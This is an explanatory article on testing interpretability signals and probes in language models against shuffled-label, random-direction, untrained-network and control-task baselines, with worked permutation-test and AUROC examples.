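# Testing a model's internal signals against random and shuffled baselines

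## Internal signals and what it means for one to carry information

A neural network computes each output through a long chain of intermediate numbers, and researchers with access to the model can read all of them. An internal signal is any number that researchers read from this chain, or calculate from the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs, and treat as a sign that, for example, an answer is right or a user wants help with a cyberattack. To test a signal against a random or shuffled baseline, researchers run the same analysis on something with no link to the truth, such as random numbers or labels in scrambled order, and see how much of the result remains.

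The standard example of why this is worth doing comes from brain imaging. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) reports an MRI experiment on a dead salmon. The researchers showed it fifteen photographs of people in social situations, each for ten seconds followed by twelve seconds of rest, and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels. For each voxel, the researchers compared the photograph periods with the rest periods, and counted the voxel as active if noise alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a thousand tests. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

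"Once in a thousand" describes a single test. Across 8,064 tests on pure noise, that threshold gives about eight false alarms on average. The software also smooths the image, which makes neighbouring voxels resemble each other, so false alarms tend to come in clumps that look like a brain region. Researchers can correct for multiple comparisons by limiting either the chance of even a single false alarm anywhere in the image (the family-wise error rate) or the expected share of false alarms among the voxels reported (the false discovery rate). Under either correction the salmon had no active voxels, even with the limit relaxed to 25%. Every major software package offered these corrections, but in a later journal version of the poster, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that only 193 of 260 brain-imaging studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* used them, as did 9 of 42 at one conference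 poster session.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" to mean a full analysis that produces an explanation of a system with no relevant mechanism, such as a language model with random weights. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the easy cases. It doesn't help in the harder ones, where the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

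### The signals

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer reads the list, computes an update and adds it to the list. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. To study refusal, for example, researchers have averaged the activations over requests the model refuses and subtracted the average over requests it accepts. The result is a direction, and pushing the activations along it changes whether the model refuses.

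A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of them and converts it into a probability, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models.

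Output confidence can be measured without access to the model's layers. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses three measures of it to score answers to medical questions. The first is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. The second is the share of repeated samples that agree with the model's main answer. The third, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked a yes/no question, divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

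A value head is an extra output that developers train to predict future reward, or the chance that the current attempt will succeed. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, uses one to evaluate a position without playing the game to its end.

Attribution scores measure how much a part of the input, or a component of the model, contributed to an output. The direct method replaces a component's activations with those from a different input and measures how much the output changes. Faster methods estimate this change from gradients. Researchers use these scores to find the few attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that let a model finish "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

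Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, which most single activations do not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a deployment in which the interpretability company Goodfire and the retailer Rakuten use probes on SAE features to detect personal data.

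### Information about correctness

Let T be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let R be the value of the signal. Saying that R carries information about correctness means only that the probability of being right, P(T = 1 | R = r), differs between values of r. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right. The signal is high on 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and low on the other 50, of which 20 are right. The best estimate of the probability that an answer is right is 60% if the signal is unknown, 80% if it is high and 40% if it is low.

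Mutual information turns this difference into a number. It uses log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what actually happened. A prediction of 80% costs 0.22 if the answer is right and 1.61 if it is wrong. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, state the relation in a form that carries over directly:

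I(T; R) = (lowest average log-loss without R) − (lowest average log-loss with R)

In the example, this is 0.673 − 0.587 = 0.086 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is zero exactly when the probability of being right is the same at every value of the signal.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so a prediction of 80% scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong. Here the signal lowers the average score from 0.24 to 0.20. Every estimate moved by 0.2, so the average squared shift is 0.04, the same as the drop in the score. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives this equality as the general rule for squared loss.

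AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example, the right answer scores higher in half of the pairs and ties in five-twelfths of them, so the AUROC is 0.71. Calibration depends only on whether stated probabilities match frequencies, such as whether 80% of the answers a predictor puts at 80% are right.

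These measures can come apart. The last row below keeps the same signal but attaches inflated probabilities to it.

| Prediction | AUROC | Log-loss | Brier score | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0.50 | 0.673 | 0.24 | yes |
| 80% if high, 40% if low | 0.71 | 0.587 | 0.20 | yes |
| 99% if high, 90% if low | 0.71 | 1.176 | 0.34 | no |

A signal that gives every answer the same score can be perfectly calibrated, yet it is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. An overconfident signal can rank answers as well as a calibrated one and still do worse than the constant signal when its scores are read as probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* A small model answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions in a logic test and was wrong on half of them. The gap between its internal scores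 for "YES" and "NO" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, but the gap was always on the "YES" side of the cut-off.

The formula for mutual information assumes the best possible predictor, which nobody has. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines a version limited to a chosen family of predictors, such as linear ones. This limit matters for AI models because a fixed computation produces their activations from the text. A predictor with unlimited computing power could get any information the activations contain about correctness from the text alone, but the activations can make that information easier to extract.

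### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The model's activations reveal whether its answer is right" could mean that the signal predicts whether the answer is right, that it does so better than something simpler, that training put the information there, or that the model uses the information. Each claim needs its own evidence.

A signal predicts the truth if the probability that the model is right changes with it. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, so 0.5 is a fair baseline if the researcher ran only one test. If the researcher tries every layer and reports the best, that result can exceed 0.5 by chance. For accuracy, 50% can be the wrong baseline even with a single test. If a model gets 94% of its answers right, a detector that marks every answer as correct is 94% accurate.

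Predicting better than a simpler method is a harder standard, and usually the one that matters in practice, because a probe should add something that simpler methods don't provide. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compares the problem to a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the question is hard, and who will often be right without looking at the student. In the logic test of Villuri and colleagues, a score based on word overlap alone reached an AUROC of 0.76. A probe that scored 0.75 on that test would look impressive against the chance level of 0.5 but would add nothing obvious to what word overlap already provides.

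The quantity of interest is added information, I(T; R | O), where O is the simpler predictor. Adding R can improve a fitted probe even when R adds no information, as Liang and colleagues show with a small example. Suppose O takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and answers are right 50% of the time when O is 0 and 73% of the time when O is −1 or 1. A logistic regression on O can't rise at both ends, and because the rates at −1 and 1 are equal, its best fit is flat. Adding R = O² lets the regression match all three rates exactly, which lowers log-loss by about 0.026 nats. But O determines O², so the added information is zero, and the gain comes entirely from the first regression being too rigid.

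To show that training put the information there, researchers need to compare the model with an untrained network. Text already contains many clues, and random layers preserve many of them. In one experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes for the sentiment of film reviews clearly beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but they did not differ significantly at any layer from probes on copies of BERT with random weights. A probe like that may still sort reviews quite well, but it is poor evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment.

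Predictive accuracy, however high, doesn't show that the model uses a signal, because activations can contain information that later layers never use. Testing for use requires an intervention. Researchers remove the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction, run the rest of the model, and check whether its behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues warn that if the behaviour doesn't change, this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because it may also be stored elsewhere. They also warn that the removal can damage other things.

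Not every purpose needs all four. A company that filters dangerous requests can use any signal that outperforms alternatives that cost less to run, even if the model itself doesn't use that signal, but a scientist explaining how the model works needs to know whether the model uses it. For either purpose, an accuracy of 80%, against 50% for chance, establishes very little. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the comparisons researchers have used instead, including those with the most common label, simpler representations of the text and randomised models.

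### Why the most confident cases need their own test

An average over all answers hides how well a signal works at its extremes, which matters because people usually set a threshold and act only on what lies beyond it. The "most confident" cases here are those with the most extreme values. The monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) flags a text at the first token whose score passes an alert threshold, and it must raise very few false alarms, since blocking too many ordinary conversations would make the service unusable. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system treats a request as harmless below the lower one and as an attack above the upper one, and it sends only the cases in between to a slower and more expensive language model, so the probe's score alone settles the most extreme cases. Kirin uses a probe to choose which answers to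 withhold, which raised accuracy by 4.2 points among the 70% of answers kept.

A signal with a high AUROC can still give its highest scores to wrong answers. Suppose a signal scores 500 right and 500 wrong answers, and ranks every right answer above every wrong one, except for ten wrong answers that get the highest scores of all. Its AUROC is 0.98, but the ten answers it rates most confident are all wrong.

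The direct test is to compare the accuracy of the top-scoring answers with that of an equally large random sample. But there are few top-scoring answers, and accuracy varies a lot in small samples. If 60% of all answers are right, twenty drawn at random will include fifteen or more right ones about one time in eight. So getting fifteen of the twenty top-scoring answers right is only weak evidence that the signal carries information.

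## How to build a baseline that cannot know the answer

A formula gives the chance that a random sample of answers does as well as the most confident ones. No such formula exists for most work on internal signals, because researchers train a probe, try it at many layers and report the best result. They can still estimate how often luck alone would produce a result as good as the real one by repeating the whole analysis many times on random or shuffled data.

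"Truth-blind" describes such a comparison but is not an established term. Papers use the terms "null model", "control", "sanity check" and "permutation floor", sometimes for the same thing.

### The test, step by step

The researcher first chooses a statistic, a single number that is higher when the signal is better, such as the AUROC of a probe at its best layer. Then comes the null, a rule for removing the link to the truth. A common one is to deal the labels "right" and "wrong" out again at random across the answers. The researcher reruns the analysis B times, with a fresh shuffle each time, and records the statistic. Together the B results approximate the null distribution, and the p-value is

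p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.68, and 3 of 99 shuffled reruns score at least 0.68. Then p = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. If the signal carried no information, a result this good would turn up about 4% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the signal is worthless, and it is a poor measure of how useful the signal is. With 10,000 answers, half of them right, an AUROC of 0.52 gives a p-value below 0.001, but hardly anyone would want to rely on a signal that weak.

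The added 1 counts the real arrangement of the labels among the random ones, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows. If the labels have nothing to do with the signal, the real arrangement is just one more shuffle, and its result is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 results. The probability that it ranks first by chance is therefore 1/(B + 1), which is the p-value the formula gives for a first-place result.

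A permutation test is too lenient if the researcher doesn't add 1 to both the count of null results that match the signal and the number of reruns. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) calculates the size of the error. With 20 reruns and a threshold of 0.05, a researcher who just divides the count by 20 will accept the signal if at most one null result matches it, which happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5% of the time. The problem gets worse with many simultaneous tests. If a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes with no real effect will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple comparisons can raise those p-values above zero.

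With 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value, 20 reruns are enough to get below 0.05, because the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the test is valid for any number of reruns, B, which only limits how small p can get. A single rerun can never give a p-value below 0.5. Nineteen can give exactly 0.05, and *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* recommends choosing B so that the significance threshold is a possible p-value. Twenty is still a bare minimum, because if one rerun matches or beats the real result by chance, the p-value rises from 0.048 to 0.095. Two researchers with the same data could therefore easily reach opposite conclusions. By the formula in *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, about 1,900 reruns are needed to reduce the standard error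 of a p-value near 0.05 to 0.005.

The language model only has to run once, because its activations stay the same when the labels change. Each rerun only retrains the probe. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training, makes this step fast with ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The researcher computes the matrix once and multiplies it by each new set of shuffled labels. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles with 2,000 texts and 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression.

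### What to randomise

The choice of null decides what a low p-value means.

| Null | What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns "right" and "wrong" at random, then retrains the probe | Would the analysis find as much if there were nothing to find? |
| Shuffled signal values | Reassigns the finished scores at random across answers | Do this signal's scores go with correctness at all? |
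| Random direction | Reads the activations along an arbitrary direction | Is the chosen direction better than any other? |
| Constant or majority answer | Gives every example the same score or label | Does the signal add anything to the overall success rate? |
| Untrained network | Replaces all weights with random ones | Did training put the information there? |
| Partly randomised network | Keeps some weights, such as those that turn tokens into numbers, and randomises the rest | Which part of the network supplies the information? |
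| Rotated activations | Applies one random rotation to all the activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |

For a finished signal, shuffling the labels is equivalent to shuffling the scores, because only the pairing between them matters. The two differ when there is a probe to train. Keeping the trained probe and shuffling only the test labels tests whether that probe beats chance. Shuffling all the labels and training a new probe each time tests whether any probe could have learned to beat chance from these data. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) draws this distinction and recommends repeating the whole procedure, including training, after each shuffle to answer the second question.

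Shuffling the labels and shuffling the scores also differ when a third quantity, such as output confidence, is involved. Shuffling the labels also breaks the link between confidence and correctness, while shuffling the scores preserves it. Other shuffles keep more of the data's structure. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, shuffle each feature separately among examples with the same label. Each feature still predicts the label as well as before, but the features no longer vary together within each label, so the test shows whether a classifier was using their combinations.

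The majority answer needs no reruns because it always gives the same result. Untrained and partly randomised networks need several runs because each set of random weights behaves a little differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses both in its three probing experiments. Rotation is useful for claims about single neurons, but it can't test an ordinary linear probe because the probe's weights can be rotated to match, leaving its score unchanged.

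A signal can pass one reasonable null test and fail another. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) applies a probe for conflicts between a model's memory and the text it is reading to a new set of claims. At its best layer, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94. No shuffle of the labels came close to that score, which gave a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest possible with that number of shuffles. The paper then compares the probe with 2,000 random directions. At many layers the probe's scores were indistinguishable from theirs, including at layers 8 and 11, where it scored 0.22 and 0.18, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. This is probably because the two groups of claims differ in many ways at once, so nearly any direction separates them, scoring either well above or well below chance. If so, the labels mark a real difference, but the probe's direction often separates the groups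 no better than a random one.

### The hundred most confident answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 70% of them are right. A researcher takes the 100 answers with the highest confidence signal and finds that 78 are right. The baseline is a random 100 of the same 1,000 answers, chosen without regard to which are right.

A random sample of 100 answers contains 70 right ones on average. The standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 4.6 percentage points if the researcher draws from an unlimited supply, and just under 4.4 if they draw from 1,000 without replacement. The signal's 78 is a little less than two standard deviations above the average. A random sample contains at least 78 right answers about 4% of the time, so the signal narrowly passes the usual 5% threshold.

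Now suppose the researcher also looks at the 100 shortest questions, and 77 of those answers are right. Question length doesn't depend on the model's answer, and the researcher didn't use the labels to pick it, but short questions may be easier. If the two groups don't overlap, the one-point difference between them is far smaller than the chance variation of about six points. The signal did better than a random choice, but the researcher hasn't shown that it does more than pick out short questions. It would be a mistake to argue that the signal is better because it passes at p = 0.04 while length fails at about 0.07, since the researcher needs to compare the signal directly with length.

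A better test controls for length by sorting the questions into ten groups of similar length and shuffling the signal's values only within each group. The shuffled signals then keep the real signal's bias toward short questions. If the real signal still identifies more right answers than the shuffled ones, it must be responding to something other than the length differences between groups.

The choice of 100 as the cut-off also matters. If the researcher tried the top 50, 100, 200, 300 and 400 and reported the best result, p = 0.04 overstates the evidence. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies the p-value by the number of attempts, which gives 0.20. A more exact method is to try all five cut-offs on every random ordering too, and keep the best result each time.

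### Text and confidence as harder comparisons

Researchers should separately report comparisons that are not truth-blind, such as a surface baseline, which learns from the correct labels but sees only the text. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts from a model's activations whether the program it is about to write will work. The probe's AUROC was 0.881. A predictor fitted only to prompt length scored 0.657, so about 0.16 of the probe's apparent lead over chance can be obtained from prompt length alone. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes scored below a simple length rule in all 20 runs.

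A signal can easily beat random directions and still predict no better than the words in the text. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates texts that follow the rules from texts that break them. They calibrated it on ten datasets and tested it on an eleventh, leaving each one out in turn. Its average AUROC was 0.728, against 0.557 for random directions. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, also averaged 0.728. Results varied widely between datasets. The direction scored 0.783 against the bag-of-words model's 0.523 on one compliance dataset, but 0.549 against 0.865 on a legal one.

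Output confidence also belongs in a separate category, because models tend to be more confident when they are right. This relates it to the truth even before anyone fits it to labels, and it is often harder to beat than the text. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe for whether a language model is prone to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat a word-based predictor by 0.11 AUROC, but it beat a fitted measure of the model's uncertainty by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The probe would have looked much more valuable than it is if it had been compared only with random directions and text.

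### The best of 32 layers

Suppose a researcher tests 32 layers on 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and none of the layers contains any information about which answers are right. For a fixed score, *A Link between Coding Theory and Cross-Validation with Applications* (2021) gives the formula for the null distribution of the AUROC. With m right and n wrong answers, its standard deviation is √((m + n + 1) / 12mn), here 0.058. A single layer will score between 0.44 and 0.56 about two times in three, but the best of 32 independent layers will average about 0.62. Four times in five, at least one layer will pass the 5% threshold for a single test, which is just under 0.60. To hold the chance of any false alarm to 5%, the researcher would need to require about 0.67. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the best layer would average only 0.54.

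Real layers aren't independent. Each makes a limited change to the activations it receives, so neighbouring layers give similar scores and there are fewer separate opportunities to get a high score by chance. The null distribution for a trained probe also has no general formula, because it depends on the learning method and the data. Rerunning the analysis accounts for both problems, as long as the researcher picks the best layer again in every rerun.

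The shuffled-label test in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* shows why a baseline should be measured the same way as the result it is compared with. The researchers trained probes at every second layer of four models to tell right medical answers from wrong ones, and tested them on four writing styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. They then shuffled the training labels and trained the probes again. The probes trained on shuffled labels had an AUROC of 0.488, averaged over all layers. The paper compares this with 0.71 to 0.77 for the real labels.

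But the study's main results come from the best layer, which the researchers chose using the same held-out answers they used for the score. The fair comparison is with the best layer of the shuffled probes, which averages 0.557 over the 16 combinations of model and style and reaches 0.622 in one of them. The real probes are still clearly ahead, so the conclusion that they respond to correctness holds, but their lead is smaller than the figure of 0.488 suggests. Each combination also has only one shuffled value, which gives a rough idea of the score chance produces but not of how high chance could push it.

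*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tests whether the activations of Polish language models differ between 42 famous people and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka chose the best layer again within every shuffle, and 5% of the shuffled results exceeded an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.74. A real result of 0.70 would therefore not have been evidence of a difference, even though it is well above 0.5. The real probes reached 0.99 or more. They did much worse at the harder task of predicting whether the model's answers about a famous athlete were right, and in one case the probe scored below its own shuffled level.

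*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) follows the same procedure for true and false statements. It repeats the 29-layer scan for each of 200 shuffles and keeps the highest AUROC from each. None of the 200 values reached the highest AUROC from the unshuffled data, so p = 1/201.

A shuffled baseline can produce too many false alarms if it leaves out the step of selecting a method. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated health data with no real effect and picked the best of eight methods of analysis. When the shuffled reruns used only the winning method, the test gave a false alarm 24% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%. When every rerun repeated the search, the rate was 4%. Both rates are imprecise because each rests on only 25 to 30 simulations, but the rate fell because repeating the search raised the passing AUROC from 0.667 to 0.719.

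Researchers can also choose the layer on data that play no part in the final score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects it by cross-validation within the training set, and Sadhu and colleagues use separate parts of their data to choose the layer, choose the threshold and run the final test. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures the difference this makes in models that read brain waves. Choosing the layer on the test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, a middle layer seemed to beat the model's output but did worse than the output once the researchers chose the layer on separate data. In eleven cases the advantage was real. The largest of these advantages also appeared in an untrained copy of the network, so choosing the layer on separate data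 still did not show that training was responsible.

A researcher who wants to make claims about several layers, not only the best one, needs a correction for multiple comparisons. Under Bonferroni's correction, each of 32 layers must reach p = 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, which takes at least 639 reruns. Taking the maximum over layers in each rerun needs only 20 to get below 0.05, because it treats the whole search as one test. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, apply a correction to input features. They replace a feature with plausible alternatives many times, compute a p-value with the added 1 and then limit the false discovery rate. They also warn of the "winner's curse", in which the top result of a search has probably benefited from luck, so its score is too high even when its effect is real.

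Fixing the layer and the statistic in advance avoids the problem, as *Excess Separability* does by testing a single number named beforehand. The reruns can only repeat choices that are part of the procedure, so, as Alve notes, they can't correct for decisions a researcher made while developing the method on the same data.

### Keeping related examples together

Suppose a researcher asks a model 50 questions and samples 20 answers to each. If the model gets most questions either always right or always wrong, the 1,000 answers provide little more information than 50 independent examples. If answers to the same question appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can identify the question and predict the outcome it had in training. Even with a clean split, a statistical test that treats all 1,000 answers as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty in its result.

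Alve measured the second problem in simulated wearable-sensor data with many recordings per person and no real effect. A test that treated every recording as independent found an effect in 70% to 80% of simulations, and adding more people didn't help. Shuffling labels by person, so that all of one person's recordings received the same new label, lowered the rate to between 2.5% and 10%.

Shuffling labels by person can also expose a bad split, where the same person's recordings are in both the training and test sets. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) shuffles the disease labels across people but gives all of one person's recordings the same label. A classifier that only recognises people can still predict the shuffled labels, so its shuffled scores are also high and its real score doesn't stand out from them.

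Studies of truth often use pairs, such as one right and one wrong answer to the same question. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* keeps both answers on the same side of the split and keeps them together when it resamples the data to estimate uncertainty. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also keeps pairs together in its splits, and it shuffles the labels by randomly swapping "true" and "false" within pairs. Each shuffled dataset therefore still has one statement labeled true and one labeled false on every topic, like the real dataset.

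### Matching the random picks

A random choice is a fair comparison only if it resembles the real one in everything except its link to the truth. The most confident answers should be compared with the same number of answers chosen at random. A random direction should come from the same layer as the real one, because layers differ in how large their activations are and how much they vary.

Activations also vary much more along some directions than others. A direction drawn uniformly at random will mostly miss the few along which texts differ strongly, so it can be too easy a baseline to beat. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* therefore also draws random directions that follow the spread of the activations.

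When researchers only read a signal, the length of a direction (its norm) doesn't affect the ranking of scores, because doubling the length doubles every score. When they add the direction to the activations, a longer one disturbs the model more. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds a concept's direction at one of ten positions and tests whether the model can report which one. The researchers repeated this with random directions of the same strength at the same place, 180,000 times for each of three models. The models named the right position in 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of trials, far less often than with real concepts, so a strong disturbance alone doesn't explain the result.

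*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) adds a direction for a language to help a model solve maths problems in that language. The score was 65.87 with the real directions and 62.43 with random ones of the same norm, and the real directions scored higher in 10 of 12 languages. For a different benchmark, the paper compares the real directions with random ones whose norm is always 1, so a gap in scores there could come from the direction or from the difference in norm.

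A random direction should also get the same chances to score well as the real one. Sadhu and colleagues selected layers for their random directions the same way they did for their compliance direction. On their main dataset, the random directions reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.952 for the real direction and 0.896 for a model that used only the words.

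## Probes against shuffled labels, control tasks and untrained networks

A probe may beat shuffled labels and random directions for reasons other than what the model learned. It may have memorised which words go with which labels, or the answer may be so plain in the text that a probe could also recover it from a network with random weights. Researchers developed tests for both problems between 2018 and 2020, working mostly on grammar because linguists had already labelled large collections of text by hand.

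### Untrained encoders

In *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues trained probes to recognise ten properties of a sentence, such as its length, the tense of its main verb and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The probes read the output of an encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one list of numbers. One encoder was an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word and updates a running summary. The researchers trained it on translation and several other tasks, and also tested a copy with random weights that received the same ready-made word vectors as input.

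Probes on the untrained copy did surprisingly well. They recognised the tense of the main verb 89.2% of the time, against 90.5% for the copy trained to translate English into German. In telling whether a noun or verb had been replaced with an odd one, the untrained copy scored 73.3% and the trained copy 73.4%, while a plain average of the word vectors scored only 54.2%. The untrained copy was far better at showing which of 1,000 words a sentence contained (88.8% against 56.0%). Training helped most with sentence structure, for example raising accuracy on the top-level pattern of phrases from 71.8% to 82.2%.

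Conneau and colleagues suggest that the random network encodes each word's position because it multiplies the word vectors by a random matrix at every step. Position shouldn't help to find odd words, which could be anywhere in the sentence, and the researchers don't explain the result on odd words.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) randomised the word vectors as well. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech (45 tags, such as noun and verb) and a finer set of 1,327 tags that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. When trained on all the labelled data, probes on the untrained network scored only 3 points below those on the best trained model for parts of speech and 8 points below for the finer tags.

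The gap between trained and untrained networks widened when the probes were trained on only 1% of the labelled sentences. The best trained model lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer tags, while the untrained network fell below even a simple table of each word's most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that with plenty of data a probe can memorise combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which requires only that the activations identify those words. They tested this by training probes to name a nearby word, and probes on the untrained network did better than those on any trained one. A comparison with an untrained network can therefore depend heavily on how much data the probe gets.

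### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured memorisation directly. Its control task keeps the sentences and the set of 45 tags but gives each distinct word one random tag, with common tags drawn more often. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test data is labelled an adverb, whatever the sentence.

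This differs from an ordinary shuffle, which would give each occurrence of "dog" its own random tag. No probe can predict shuffled tags on new sentences, however large it is. A probe can do well on the control task by recognising words and remembering their tags, but only for words that occurred in its training data. The researchers define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

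They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from LSTMs, using about 40,000 sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes score nearly the same on the real tags. But the large multilayer probe also reached 92.8% accuracy on a tagging scheme with no grammar in it, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, because it has about 46,000 weights and a fairly small number of common words make up most of any text.

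A second control task covers grammatical links, where the probe must find the word that each word depends on. Each distinct word is randomly assigned one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The multilayer probe scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the usual way to limit such probes at the time, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. For parts of speech, reducing it from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity by 12 points.

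Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The last column here follows from the other two.

| Linear probe on | Real tags | Selectivity | Random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 20.6 | 75.7% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 71.2% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 65.2% |

Probes on the second layer are barely more accurate than probes on an untrained network, but they are the most selective of the three. Hewitt and Liang conclude that these probes rely less on recognising words. That's plausible, though nearly all of the difference in selectivity comes from lower accuracy on the random tags. A layer can become more selective just by making words harder to identify, without representing grammar any better.

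Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard baseline in their 2026 review, and take a high value to mean that the model's activations encode the property. But the untrained LSTM had a selectivity of 20.6, so a high value isn't enough to show that the encoding came from training. Low selectivity is ambiguous too, because it shows that a probe could have scored well by memorising, but not whether it did.

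### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be small. The log-loss of any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the labels, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They therefore argue that researchers should use the best probe available, whatever its size, to estimate how much information the activations contain about the labels. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes grammar or that the probe has learned the task, but Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between the two.

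The simplest probes can miss information that a model's activations contain. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to use a reasoning model's activations partway through its written reasoning to predict which of four options it would eventually choose. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance, but probes that learned which tokens to weigh most, and pooled information across them, succeeded.

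Pimentel and colleagues then prove that BERT's activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. Let S be a sentence, R the activations BERT computes from it and T its grammatical tags. Computation can't add information about T, so I(T; R), the information R contains about T, is at most I(T; S). If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, S can in principle be recovered from R, so I(T; S) is also at most I(T; R). In that case the two are equal, and the activations contain exactly as much information about the grammar as the sentence does.

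This proof doesn't depend on training. A network with random weights will almost certainly also give different sentences different activations, and so preserve all the information. The trained and untrained networks therefore score the same by this measure, even if the results from a real probe differ between them.

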